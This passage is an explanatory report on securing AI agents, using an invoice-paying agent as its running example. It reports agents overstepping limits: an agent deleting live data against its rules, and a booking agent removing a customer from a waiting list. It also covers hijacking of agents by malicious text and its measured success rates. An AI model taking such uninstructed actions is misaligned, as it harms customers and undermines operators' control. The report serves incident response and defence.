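Revocation works only if the payment system checks whether a permission is still valid each time the agent uses it. Some systems accept a permission until it expires without checking with the issuer, so a revoked permission can keep working for up to ten minutes.

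If the invoice agent passes step 5 to a research agent, it should pass on only the right to search the company register. Fisher and Galluzzo mention Transaction Tokens, an emerging specification intended to help narrow authority as one agent delegates to another. With only that right, the research agent can't pay anybody, but it can still report a false confirmation, which the invoice agent may accept. The conditions in the table guard against this because they depend on the employee's phone call and the firm's own records, which the research agent's answer can't replace.

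### Hijacking tests and a common vocabulary

Narrow permissions limit what an attacker can do with a hijacked agent. In January 2025, NIST published tests of how often hijacking succeeds, measured by whether malicious text could divert an agent from its user's task. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest newly developed attack succeeded 81% of the time.

Those results are nearly two years old and don't indicate how current agents would do, but they still show that a success rate depends on the attacks as well as on the agent. If one in 1,000 of the firm's 10,400 invoices a year contains a hijacking attempt, the firm should expect about one successful attack a year at the 11% rate and about eight at the 81% rate. A customer whose vendor reports a low rate should therefore ask who designed the attacks and whether they were tailored to the agent.

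A shared vocabulary would make these answers easier to compare. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a draft NIST published on 9 November, continues an earlier NIST series classifying attacks on AI. Its five contributors come from NIST, Northeastern University, the company ElevenLabs and Britain's AI Security Institute. The draft classifies attacks by the type of AI method, the stage of the system's life at which they occur, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It also describes countermeasures and includes a glossary.

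With these terms, the invoice agent's vendor could specify which attackers its reported 1% success rate covers. The figure might apply only to an attacker who can send emails but knows nothing about the agent's instructions. The vendor would need separate tests for an attacker who knows much more, such as a former employee, and for one who can do much more, such as a criminal who controls one of the agent's tools. NIST intends the taxonomy to inform later standards and practice guides, which would be the right place to specify the tests an agent should pass.

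### Incidents without an attacker

Incident response teams usually look for an intruder, but the Replit and PocketOS deletions involved no intruder. In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents without one. They are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with limited supervision, in practice the leading AI developers and those who test their models. The practices may also apply to companies that deploy such agents.

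The three agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These may be explicit or implicit, and they define the agent's task or ensure human oversight. An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. The agencies also define a near-miss as a case where there was a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but none happened.

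The definition is easiest to understand by applying it to cases:

| Case | Control incident? |
|---|---|
| PocketOS's agent deletes live data | Yes. Nobody asked for the deletion, and the agent's rules prohibited it |
| An attacker's email makes an assistant disclose files | No. The attacker directed the action |
| The invoice agent believes a false web page and pays a criminal $4,000 | Probably not. The agent stayed within its permissions |
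| A booking agent takes away another customer's place | Probably, if the operator's implicit policies ruled this out |

The Australian booking agent removed a gym customer from a waiting list. According to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026), it also booked classes further ahead than the gym allowed and could not reverse the removal. The Australian authorities cited the incident as an example of the behaviour risks in the joint guidance.

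Including implicit policies is sensible because no operator will think to write down a rule such as "do not remove strangers from waiting lists". But it means two companies could classify the same event differently. Agreed severity scores would help, but the agencies list them as future work.

The ten practices fall into five stages. The last column again uses the invoice firm as its example, although the firm is much smaller than the operators the agencies had in mind.

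| Stage | What the organisation does | At the invoice firm |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Sets technical controls and gets its staff ready | Practises withdrawing the agent's login |
| Detect | Monitors for unexpected activity, and protects the monitoring itself | Sets an alert for every changed bank account |
| Respond | Collects evidence and stops the activity | Saves the logs and holds the payment queue |
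| Recover | Checks and strengthens containment before the agent resumes | Corrects supplier records and removes excess permissions |
| Report | Coordinates with those affected, notifies government and informs the public | Tells suppliers whose payments went astray |

Much of the preparation is ordinary computer security, such as minimal access, lists of permitted network connections and rehearsals. The agencies add that organisations should expect agents to frequently find and exploit weaknesses and faulty settings. After the PocketOS incident, companies should not assume that agents won't find a key left in an old file. Many tolerate such keys because they assume no employee will look for them.

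The recovery stage is easy to rush. A firm with 200 unpaid invoices will want to restart its agent the same day, but the agent can repeat its mistake if it still has the permission that caused it. The agent may also have passed credentials or instructions to other agents, so the firm has to check those agents too.

The practices are voluntary, so the reporting stage creates no legal duty to notify anyone. Such duties come from laws such as the GDPR, which generally gives a controller 72 hours after discovering a personal data breach to report it to the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. An agent that deletes customer records could trigger this duty whether or not an attacker was involved, but a payment to the wrong company may not.

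### What outsiders can expect

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed. This criticism has some force because the practices are written for agent operators. Under them, an operator should set up a channel for reports from affected third parties and coordinate with them after an incident. The practices are much less useful to a company that loses data because of someone else's agent.

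A company that has lost data can still follow existing incident guidance, because it has to close the security gap and restore its systems whoever caused the damage. Finding out what happened is harder, because the operator holds the agent's logs and the victim may not know that an agent was involved. Someone who lost a place in a gym class because of an agent, for example, would probably blame the gym. A reporting channel helps only those who know which company to contact.

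If agents had to identify themselves to outside systems, it would be easier to trace damage to an operator. The gym could check its records to see whose agent had made the change. NIST's identity project does not yet cover this because it excludes external agents from untrusted sources. For now, usually only the operator can connect the damage to its agent, and it has an obvious reason not to disclose the connection.

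Participants at a NIST workshop on 14 May 2026 discussed a wider range of incidents, including attacks on AI systems, misuse, malfunctions and unintended actions. More than 400 people from government, industry, universities and elsewhere took part. NIST published the findings as Internal Report 8621, which it announced on 2 November in NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). Further work is needed in several areas:

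- NIST's general guidelines on responding to cyber security incidents need updating.
- Model developers may need new resources to prepare for incidents.
- Organisations need better ways to monitor systems, collect evidence and share information about incidents.
- Developers, deployers and users need to know who is responsible for what, and how to coordinate.

Unclear responsibilities would be the most immediate problem for the invoice firm. If the agent pays 40 suppliers twice on a Friday afternoon, the firm can see the payments, but its vendor holds the agent's detailed log, and perhaps only the language model's provider knows whether the model changed that week. The firm can address much of this in its vendor contract by specifying which logs the vendor keeps and for how long, what the vendor must obtain from the model provider, and whom the firm can phone at the weekend.
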